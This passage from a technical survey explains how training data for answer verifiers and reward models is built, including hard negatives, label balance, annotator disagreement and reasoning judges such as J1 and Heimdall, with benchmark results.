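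The generated examples improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter verifier from 84.0% to 86.7% with only the formula examples, 86.4% with only the error-pattern examples, and 87.5% with both. The combined gain of 3.5 points is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two sets probably fix some of the same errors. Each addition also enlarged the training set, which may explain part of the improvement. Formulas remained difficult for the 32-billion-parameter verifier, which judged 79.9% of formula answers correctly, compared with 96.2% of multiple-choice answers.

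When the models had to label responses as correct, incorrect or invalid, CompassVerifier-7B scored 85.8% and GPT-4.1 74.4%. General-purpose models were much worse at recognising invalid responses than at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and often missed repetition and truncation.

### Labels from people and labels from models

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, relied more on human checking. They collected 191,600 responses by 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks and selected about a quarter of the responses. GPT-4o labelled each one twice, with a different prompt each time. In the training set, people checked the harder maths problems and every response on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed. In the two test sets, they checked every response. The training set has 43,204 examples, including generated variations.

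One test set covers the same benchmarks and models as the training data, and the other covers seven new benchmarks and includes four new models. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was 96.9% accurate on the first and 95.5% on the second. GPT-4o scored 96.4% and 96.2%.

On VerifierBench, however, Liu and colleagues found that the same small xVerify model was only 79.8% accurate. It judged 95.7% of multiple-choice answers correctly but only 60.8% of formulas. Chen and colleagues drew their test sets from a general pool of responses, whereas VerifierBench keeps only disputed ones. A verifier's accuracy therefore means little unless we know how the test responses were chosen. The two teams also used different labelling rules. Annotators for xVerify had no "invalid" label and marked a response incorrect if it broke off before giving a clear answer.

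Chen and colleagues also tested judges trained to score quality. On the first test set, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 reached 75.1%, and the 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached 51.8%. Chen and colleagues argue that applying a threshold to such a judge's score is unreliable because the judge was not trained to make yes-or-no decisions. These judges also started from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

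Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained their verifier on 160,000 responses without using human labels. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote four responses to each of 40,000 questions during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled each response by comparing its last line with the reference answer. Because the policy improved during training, the responses varied in quality and formatting, and Su and colleagues expected this variation to make the verifier more robust. The 570,000 examples they released are a separate set of questions and reference answers for reinforcement learning, without labelled responses.

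They wanted a trained verifier because many of their reference answers are too complex for simple rules. Only 60% of their maths problems and 45% of their questions from other subjects have a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The reference answers to their school maths problems average 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K.

To justify using a model's labels, Su and colleagues measured how well the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with those of GPT-4o, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was above 0.86 for maths and 0.88 for the other subjects. This suggests that comparing an answer with a good reference is a fairly well-defined task, although the two models could also agree on a wrong verdict.

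*CoSineVerifier* (2025) describes a verifier for scientific questions that involve calculation. Its training data included examples labelled by majority vote and synthetic examples of rare cases. Removing either set reduced accuracy, but removing the majority-vote examples reduced it more.

### What the data has to include

These datasets differ in size and in who supplied the labels, but their developers were guarding against similar errors. The dice question illustrates them:

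| The data should include | Error this prevents | Dice example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in unusual forms | Rejecting correct responses | "6/36" when the reference is 1/6 |
| Hard negatives | Accepting wrong responses | Polished working that ends in 1/12 |
| Correct and incorrect responses to the same question | Judging the question's difficulty instead of the response | Both of the responses above |
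| Responses from many models | Mistakes on unfamiliar styles of writing | One-line replies and long chains of reasoning |
| Checked reference answers | Learning from wrong labels | A reference misprinted as 1/12 |

Unusual forms are the easiest of these to produce, because anyone who knows one correct answer can rewrite it. Chen and colleagues generated three to five equivalent expressions for each reference answer in maths. They also relabelled multiple-choice options with numbers or Roman numerals and varied the closing sentence of responses, such as by changing "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B".

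Hard negatives take more work to find, because a randomly chosen wrong answer is often obviously wrong. Liu and colleagues found them by keeping responses on which judges disagreed. Most of these responses were incorrect, which the researchers took as a sign that language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers too often.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models judging their own answers to questions about medical images had a strong tendency to accept wrong ones. Across all verdicts, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Because these models were checking their own work, the figure may be higher than for a trained verifier that compares another model's answer with a reference. Verifiers have also accepted responses that contain no answer, and adding such responses to the training data as negative examples reduces this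 error.

### Both labels for each question

A verifier can get training labels right without examining the response. Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and all 16 are correct on the easy half of the problems and wrong on the hard half. A verifier that accepts every solution to an easy problem and rejects every solution to a hard one gets every label right. On a problem with eight correct and eight incorrect solutions, the same strategy is right only half the time.

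Shi and Jin dropped every problem whose 16 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, then trained Heimdall on the rest by reinforcement learning. Heimdall, a thinking judge that works as a verifier, writes out its reasoning and ends with a 1 or a 0. It receives a reward of 1 if this matches the label and −1 if not.

The verifier's accuracy on solutions to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. When the researchers repeated the run with the problems that the filter had removed, the verifier was less accurate, and the gap grew as training went on. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but it does not prove that the unfiltered verifier was judging difficulty, since filtering also changes which problems the verifier trains on.

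Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose the final version of Heimdall, so AIME 2025 is a better test. With a majority vote over repeated verdicts, Heimdall's accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on the 2024 problems and 96.0% on the 2025 ones. It also correctly judged nine of ten olympiad proofs, although its training labels covered only final answers.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels answers without using reference answers. A model answers each maths question 32 times, and the method labels the most common answer correct and the rarest incorrect. The model then practises verifying each of the two an equal number of times. If the model rejects most of the solutions it checks that reach the common answer, the method skips that question.

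A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 55.8% to 81.2% at judging its own solutions to MATH500, a set of competition problems. Over the same training, the share of its majority answers that were correct rose from 75% to 88%, so many of its early labels were wrong. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of the method as a whole, so the contribution of the equal numbers is unknown. The rarest answer may also be easy to reject, since a tempting mistake would tend to appear more often.

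### The overall balance of labels

Several developers also equalise the number of correct and incorrect responses across the whole dataset. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains verifiers for scientific answers, explains that a model trained on skewed data may learn to guess the more common label instead of reasoning. Each question still needs both correct and incorrect responses. In the example with easy and hard problems, the dataset is balanced overall, but a verifier can get every label right from difficulty alone.

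Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. The table gives their results for attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Flash. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration error is the average gap between the scorer's predicted probability of success and the actual success rate. The last column gives the share of tasks solved when the scorer picks one of 32 attempts.

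| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The label ratio had little effect on how well the scorer ranked attempts, but the calibration error was more than four times as high at 1:8 as at 2:1. Cross-entropy theory predicts this because rebalancing the labels shifts the ideal probabilities but not their order. A developer who only wants to pick the best attempt can therefore mostly ignore the ratio.

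The theory does not explain every result. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves about 52% of the tasks on a single attempt, so a 1:1 ratio should match the test conditions best, but 2:1 gave a lower calibration error. The error at 1:4 was also lower than at 1:2, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

### Responses from many models

A verifier trained on only one model's responses might rely on that model's habits, such as how it phrases a successful conclusion. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) compared sources of training data for a coding verifier, using equal numbers of successes and failures. Mixing attempts by the agent under test with attempts by other models worked best.

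Shum and colleagues repeated the comparison with two coding models. They trained scorers on attempts by the model under test, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the scorer trained on both had an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.785 for the one trained on the model's own attempts and 0.778 for the one trained on Claude's. Its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.148 and 0.113 respectively. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the scorer trained on both again had the best AUC, but it was slightly worse at picking one attempt out of 32. Its picks solved 70.2% of tasks, compared with 71.0% for the scorer trained on the model's own attempts.

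Heimdall is a partial counterexample. It was trained only on one model's solutions, yet it was about 90% accurate on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Shi and Jin had removed much of the difference in style by giving Heimdall only the final summary of each solution and having another model summarise Gemini's solutions.

The number of training examples also matters. Shum and colleagues found that a scorer trained on 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. When the scorer was trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts, giving it more attempts to choose from sometimes made its choices worse. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with very large pools of maths solutions.

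### Wrong reference answers

An error in a reference answer can reverse the labels on every response to that question. If the dice reference were misprinted as 1/12, the polished but wrong response C would be labelled correct, and A and B incorrect. The harm depends on whether the verifier is given the reference. A verifier given 1/12 still learns to compare answers properly, although it will give wrong verdicts on this question. A verifier without the reference learns to treat C's counting error as sound reasoning.

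Tests for code can be wrong too. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real software projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the bug. A correct fix can then fail the tests and be labelled incorrect.

Verifiers that see the reference can rarely report such errors. In their prompt for general-purpose models, Liu and colleagues stated that the reference is always correct and told the model never to question it. The human annotators could question it, and they marked an item invalid if its reference was cut off or did not match the number of sub-questions. "Invalid" therefore covers both faulty responses and faulty questions, so a developer who treats every invalid item as a failure would blame the policy for errors in the dataset.

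A verifier that needs no reference answers can help find the errors. Shi and Jin ran Heimdall on 8,192 problems with machine-written solutions from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and asked for eight verdicts on each. It confidently rejected nearly half of the solutions. In one case, none of the options in a multiple-choice question was correct, and the solution had used a wrong value to reach one of them. The researchers checked ten of the solutions that Heimdall had rejected all eight times and found that it was right about all of them. With so small a sample, it could still be wrong about as many as a quarter of such cases. NuminaMath's developers had separately found that this synthetic data slightly reduced the performance of models trained on it, and planned to remove it.

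## How training data for reward models is built

Most prompts that reward models are meant to cover have no reference answer, so developers cannot label responses by checking them against one. Instead, they record which response someone preferred. These preferences depend on who made the choice, what the developers asked them to look for, and which responses they compared.

### What one preference example contains

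A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. If annotators rank more than two responses, developers can split the ranking into pairs. The rater's ranking of the four dice responses (A, C, B, D) gives six pairs. Each label applies to a pair, so a developer who removes B from the dataset also loses the information that C beat it.

Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, though developers often reduce the rating to a choice between the two responses for training. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A visitor who votes "both are bad" is judging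 each response on its own, and the Bradley–Terry loss cannot use that vote.

The labels come from paid annotators, from users of chat products and public arenas, and from other language models. Paid annotation is expensive. Lambert's example of a small contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Lambert expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Lambert also advises collecting comparisons between responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Preference data can therefore lose value as the model being trained changes.

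### What the label combines

One choice between two responses can reflect accuracy, completeness, tone, length and safety, so written guidelines tell annotators how to weigh these qualities. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators had to search the internet when unsure of a fact and prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. Under these rules, they should rank the bare "6/36" above the polished working that ends in 1/12, whereas the dice rater ranked them the other way round.

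The annotators also explained their choices. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations and found that annotators discussed helpfulness in 78% of them, correctness in 61%, coherence in 30%, verbosity in 24% and complexity in 8%. Standard reward-model training uses only the choice, so the model has to learn from many pairs whether a response was rejected because it was wrong or badly written.

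Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much different kinds of error affect people's ratings of a response. One group of annotators rated the overall quality of 900 responses, and another marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. The responses were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models from 2023, so the exact effects may differ for current models.

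### Preference labels and factual accuracy

Annotators can penalise only the errors they notice, and they notice fewer when a response sounds confident. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found in their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious responses.

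Asking annotators about accuracy separately does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with the wrong prompt. Changing the prompt does not affect whether a response's claims are true, and the instructions told annotators to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Annotators still marked more factual errors in the mismatched responses, so a poor overall impression probably influenced their judgment of the facts.

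Later studies also find a weak link between people's judgments and accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), before participants learned which chatbot responses were correct, they rated the accuracy of correct ones 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The difference is 0.16 standard deviations, so if the ratings were normally distributed, a random correct response would outscore a random incorrect one about 55% of the time.

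*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a small sample of preference conversations. Only 12 of 50 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that much preference data concerns recommendations, feelings and opinions, which may have no correct answer.

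Annotators do better when they have the means to check. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested three ways of labelling pairs, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good response needs | 1.1 |
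| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Several of the benchmarks test correctness, so part of the gain probably came from labels that tracked correctness better. The full protocol required annotators to look up facts and check that code worked. Such rules can make preference labels follow accuracy more closely, but the annotators then have to do much of the verification.

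### Close pairs in matching styles

A reward model soon stops learning much from pairs in which one response is obviously worse. The size of each training update depends on the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss, which has magnitude 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.5 when the model scores the two responses equally and only 0.05 once it scores the preferred response 3 points higher. In best-of-N selection and GRPO, the reward model also has to compare responses from a single policy, which are often similar in quality.

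The two responses in a pair should also match in style. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can get 80% of them right by measuring only length. Matching the lengths may not be enough, because the responses can still differ in formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes in a French public arena, therefore examines several features of presentation together and notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text.

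The benchmark RM-Bench tests how much style skews a reward model's rankings. Liu and colleagues report that INF-ORM, a model with 70 billion parameters, ranked 92% of pairs of responses correctly when the better response had the more elaborate style, 80% when the styles matched, and 54% when the worse response had the more elaborate style.

To find useful pairs of responses, Liu and colleagues looked for those that their current reward model ranked wrongly or with little confidence. For each one, they searched a large pool for up to eight similar pairs and had language models label them, using human-labelled examples as a guide. They ran this process for eight rounds. Hard negatives serve the same purpose in verifier data, but they are definitely wrong, whereas two close responses may have no clear winner.

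### When annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers identified the causes by hand for a sample of these pairs. The table shows the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

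| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and people can reasonably differ over which is better. When a response contains an error, however, annotators may disagree only because one missed a mistake that another caught. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. They agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, so the figure is approximate.

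A Bradley–Terry model could represent divided opinion by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than the majority's. A large public reward model they tested gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs where most annotators had called a tie. They proposed a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and it was better at detecting divided pairs.

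A developer of verifiers can settle a disagreement about whether 6/36 equals 1/6, but a disagreement about the necklace may have no correct answer. Developers of reward models often discard pairs that people disagree on, which removes both mistakes and genuine differences in taste.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Annotators can rate individual responses instead of comparing pairs, and a regression reward model can learn to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. The two methods were hard to compare because public datasets used different prompts and responses for each. HelpSteer2-Preference made a direct comparison possible by collecting both kinds of label for the same responses.

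For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then judged one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

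Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of this rise occurred simply because the filter removes disagreement. A better test is whether the filtered data trains a better model. RewardBench tests how well reward models choose between two responses. Keeping the widely disputed pairs lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every annotation lowered it further, to 92.3.

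Wang and colleagues trained all their models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. In one version of the Bradley–Terry loss, they multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
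| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted into pairs for the second stage | 92.9 |

Regression and the best version of Bradley–Terry scored almost the same, and combining them scored higher than either alone. Extrapolating the weight changes from the second stage raised the score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither format is clearly better, as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference.

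They also argue that developers should collect data in the format they will use. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is better, so converting the ratings into pairs loses that difference. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

The last row of the table supports this argument only weakly, because the model had already learned from those ratings in the first stage and the converted pairs added little. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train a chat model on either the collected preferences or the converted ratings. Its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 40.4% with the preferences and 32.6% with the converted ratings. However, both formats describe quality, so the experiment does not measure the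 effect of converting between preferences and correctness labels.

Training on ratings also lets a developer filter data with a fixed cut-off, because the regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. By contrast, the final Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one.

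Later work gives reason for caution about the RewardBench results. Wang and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new tests. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve scores on other benchmarks. The reward model released with HelpSteer2-Preference scored 93.9 on RewardBench but averaged 71.6 across seven benchmarks, while a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, trained only with the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged 85.8.

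Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork model on 26 million pairs selected from a public collection of 40 million. Selection mattered more than quantity, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier experiment did not improve on the initial model. Many of the rejected pairs also seem to have been labelled backwards, because reversing their labels and adding them to the training data raised the average score to 88.6.

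### Converting one kind of data into the other

Lambert's hybrid approach pairs correct responses with wrong ones. If three of eight responses are correct, this gives 3 × 5 = 15 of the 28 possible pairs. The correctness labels do not rank the responses in the other 13 pairs, because three of those pairs contain two correct responses and ten contain two wrong ones.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Correct-versus-wrong pairs | Correctness labels |
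|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

The loss is greatest on very easy and very hard prompts. If a policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts fail and give no pairs. They still give eight correctness labels that a verifier can train on, although Shi and Jin's results suggest leaving out problems whose responses all have the same label.

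The 15 pairs also provide less evidence than 15 independent pairs would, because they all come from the same eight labels. If a checker wrongly accepts one response, that response appears as the winner in five pairs, and both answers in each of those pairs are wrong.

Conversion in the other direction is harder. The dice rater's ranking includes every combination of correct and wrong responses:

| Preference | Preferred response | Other response |
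|---|---|---|
| A over B | Correct | Correct |
| A over C | Correct | Wrong |
| C over B | Wrong | Correct |
| C over D | Wrong | Wrong |

All four have the same kind of label, which does not show whether either response is correct, so someone would have to check both.

The pairs A over B and C over D are still useful because both show that the rater prefers an explained answer to a bare one. Lambert notes that models can learn from comparisons in which every response is correct or every response is wrong. From such pairs a model can learn what makes one response better, but not how to tell correct responses from wrong ones, because the same preference for explanation appears among both.

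Some annotation schemes collect partial information about correctness. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines allow "slightly better" only if the two responses do not differ in correctness, whether both are right or both are wrong. Annotators could also mark "neither response is valid", and the guidelines' example is two responses that both state the wrong time in Singapore. This mark is close to a pair of correctness labels, but Wang and colleagues excluded it because it does not identify a winner.

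### Yes-or-no judgments on named principles

Another Nvidia project tried to combine the two kinds of data. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) labelled single responses yes or no, as a developer of verifiers would. Each label also names a principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", so the labels can cover qualities other than correctness.

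The researchers extracted these labels from a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments on each response:

1. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles that each comment mentioned. For each one, it quoted the supporting words and recorded whether the response satisfied the principle fully, partly or not at all.
2. The researchers removed principles whose quotation did not match the comment. They also removed general judgments of helpfulness and principles that the response satisfied only partly.
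3. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had mentioned a similar one. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, measured the similarity.

The last step was the strictest, leaving about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, of which 33,000 were distinct. Three volunteers then checked 126 examples, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

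This check measures whether a label matches the written comment, not whether the comment is right. An annotator who missed the counting error in dice response C might praise its accuracy, and the pipeline would record "accuracy: yes". The accuracy labels therefore depend on what annotators noticed, as preference labels do.

Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a thinking judge on this data. Both take a prompt, a response and a principle, and score the response as log P(Yes) − log P(No). For comparison, they also trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model on preferences between responses from the same source. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness, while PrincipleBench, which the researchers built, also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition.

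| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | RLBFF, scalar | RLBFF, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | 83.8% |

On RM-Bench, the scalar model's advantage came largely from being less affected by style. When the worse response had the more elaborate style, it chose correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for Bradley–Terry. When the better response had the more elaborate style, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry, at 85.5% against 89.2%. It had no advantage in maths on either RM-Bench or JudgeBench, and on the accuracy questions in PrincipleBench it scored 89.4% against 91.5%.

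The choice of principle also affected the results. The researchers assigned a principle to each category of each benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the scalar model's JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, only two points above Bradley–Terry. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems they had used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to solving them. A user who does not know which principle suits a prompt may therefore benefit less.

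Wang and colleagues also used the thinking judge to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the Bradley–Terry model supplied the reward. The judge and the Bradley–Terry model differ in both their training labels and their form of output, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the labels.

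Yes-or-no labels on single responses could give RLBFF the common threshold that Bradley–Terry training lacks. The three benchmarks do not test this, because they only measure whether a model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

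## Experiments that train judges to reason before deciding

Correctness labels and preference pairs can train either scorers that output only a number or thinking judges, which write out their reasoning before deciding. Many recent projects train thinking judges by reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The procedure is the same for both objectives, so the labels determine whether the judge learns to assess correctness or quality.

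### The judge as the policy

Training repeats three steps:

1. The judge receives a prompt with one or two responses and writes several separate judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict.
2. A rule compares each verdict with the stored label. A match usually earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch 0.
3. GRPO makes the judgments that matched the label more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the judge reads dice response C, which has polished working and the wrong answer 1/12, and the stored label is "incorrect". The judge rejects the response in two of its five judgments. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the two rejections get an advantage of 1.22 and the three acceptances get −0.82. The judge may have reached one rejection by counting the six ways to make 7 and the other by objecting to the layout. Both get the same advantage because the reward depends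 only on the verdict.

Suppose the judge compares C with response B, which is only "6/36", and the stored label comes from the dice rater, who preferred C. The rule and the algorithm stay the same, but training now reinforces reasoning that favours C, the polished wrong answer.

### The training pairs in J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way on 22,000 pairs of responses, none labelled by people. They took the pairs from EvalPlanner, an earlier project that had used them with a different training algorithm.

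The prompts for 17,000 of the pairs came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model wrote a distorted version of the user's instruction and answered it, and that answer became the rejected response. If the user had asked for a vegetarian dinner, for example, the rejected response might be a good recipe for a quick chicken dinner. The other 5,000 prompts were maths problems, and the rejected response was one that did not reach the known answer.

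In this dataset, "better" therefore means correct for the maths pairs and following the instruction the user actually gave for the chat pairs. Following instructions is only part of what people prefer, and the labels don't record anyone's taste in length, tone or format.

The judge receives a prompt to reason and then choose between responses A and B, with suggestions to state criteria and, where helpful, write a reference answer. The trained judges did both and also rechecked whether the responses were correct. When a judge relies on a reference answer it wrote itself, its verdict can be no more reliable than that answer.

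Pairwise judges often have position bias, meaning their verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and tested two rewards: a correctness reward, which gives 1 for each right verdict, and a consistency reward, which gives 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random gets the correctness reward half the time and the consistency reward a quarter of the time.

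### Gains on correctness and on preference

The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark tests the two objectives separately. Its preference part has 10,200 pairs labelled by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Its correctness part has 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers, in maths, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following.

| Model | Preference | Correctness |
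|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before judge training | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| J1-8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before judge training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1-70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's correctness score by 7.2 points. Its preference score rose by 0.4 points, which is within sampling error for a test of this size. Accuracy rose most on maths, from 73.1% to 86.0%. It also rose on code, from 59.6% to 66.0%, although the training set had no dedicated coding section.

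The labels may explain the difference, since the chat pairs don't reflect human preferences. Chatbot Arena votes are also hard to predict because people disagree, and even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored only 68.0%. The smaller judge gained about four points on each half, so this kind of training can improve preference judgments when the starting model is weak.

The scalar reward model beat J1-70B by two points on preference and lost to it by six on correctness. The two models have different starting points and training data, so the comparison does not measure the effect of reasoning. It does show that a scorer that writes no reasoning can predict people's votes about as well as these judges.

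### Learning to reason and learning to judge

The Llama models were not reasoning models before J1 training, so the gains could come from learning to reason at length rather than from learning to judge. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate 800,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. It scored 71.1% on the correctness half, so general reasoning training achieved three quarters of J1's gain. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right with the two answers in both orders, it scored only 46.0%, compared with 48.6% for the original Llama model and 60.0% for J1-70B.

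EvalPlanner used the same pairs as J1 but trained its judge with direct preference optimization on good and bad examples of reasoning. Its 70-billion-parameter judge scored 65.6% on preference and 70.2% on correctness, slightly below J1 on both. The choice between these two algorithms therefore matters less than whether the judge is trained at all.

In a later version of *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from Qwen3-32B, a model that already reasons before it answers. Its correctness score rose from 66.5% to 74.6%, so training on judgments can improve a judge beyond what general reasoning ability provides. Mixing pairwise and pointwise tasks in training raised the score further, to 76.8%. The reported averages over the two halves of PPE imply that the preference score stayed at about 67%.

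Outside PPE, this model gained much less than Llama did. Its RewardBench score rose by 2.7 points and its JudgeBench score by 0.6, compared with 7.9 and 11.4 for the Llama-based J1-70B. Part of the Llama judges' improvement on those benchmarks probably came from learning to reason.

### Flipped verdicts and tied scores

A pointwise judge cannot have position bias, because it sees one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one from the same pairs. The judge scores each response separately from 0 to 10, and receives a reward of 1 if the preferred response has the higher score. The table compares judges on the correctness half of PPE. The last column counts the pairs on which a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped, or a pointwise judge gave both responses the same score.

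| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise, correctness reward | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| 70B, pairwise, correctness reward | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% |

The consistency reward reduced flips by eight points and lowered accuracy in the original order by less than one point. The pointwise judges scored better still, but the measure favours them, because random verdicts are right in both orders a quarter of the time, while random scores put the right response first almost half the time. The pointwise judges were undecided less often, but they were no better at telling the responses apart. If each flip or tie counts as half right, both formats reach about 58% accuracy with the smaller model and 72% with the larger one.

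Ties can still lower accuracy a lot. With one score per response, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge got only 50.6% on the preference half of PPE. Averaging 32 sampled scores per response made ties rarer and raised accuracy to 65.1%. On the correctness half, averaging raised accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%, about a point higher than the pairwise judge got by taking a vote over 32 verdicts.

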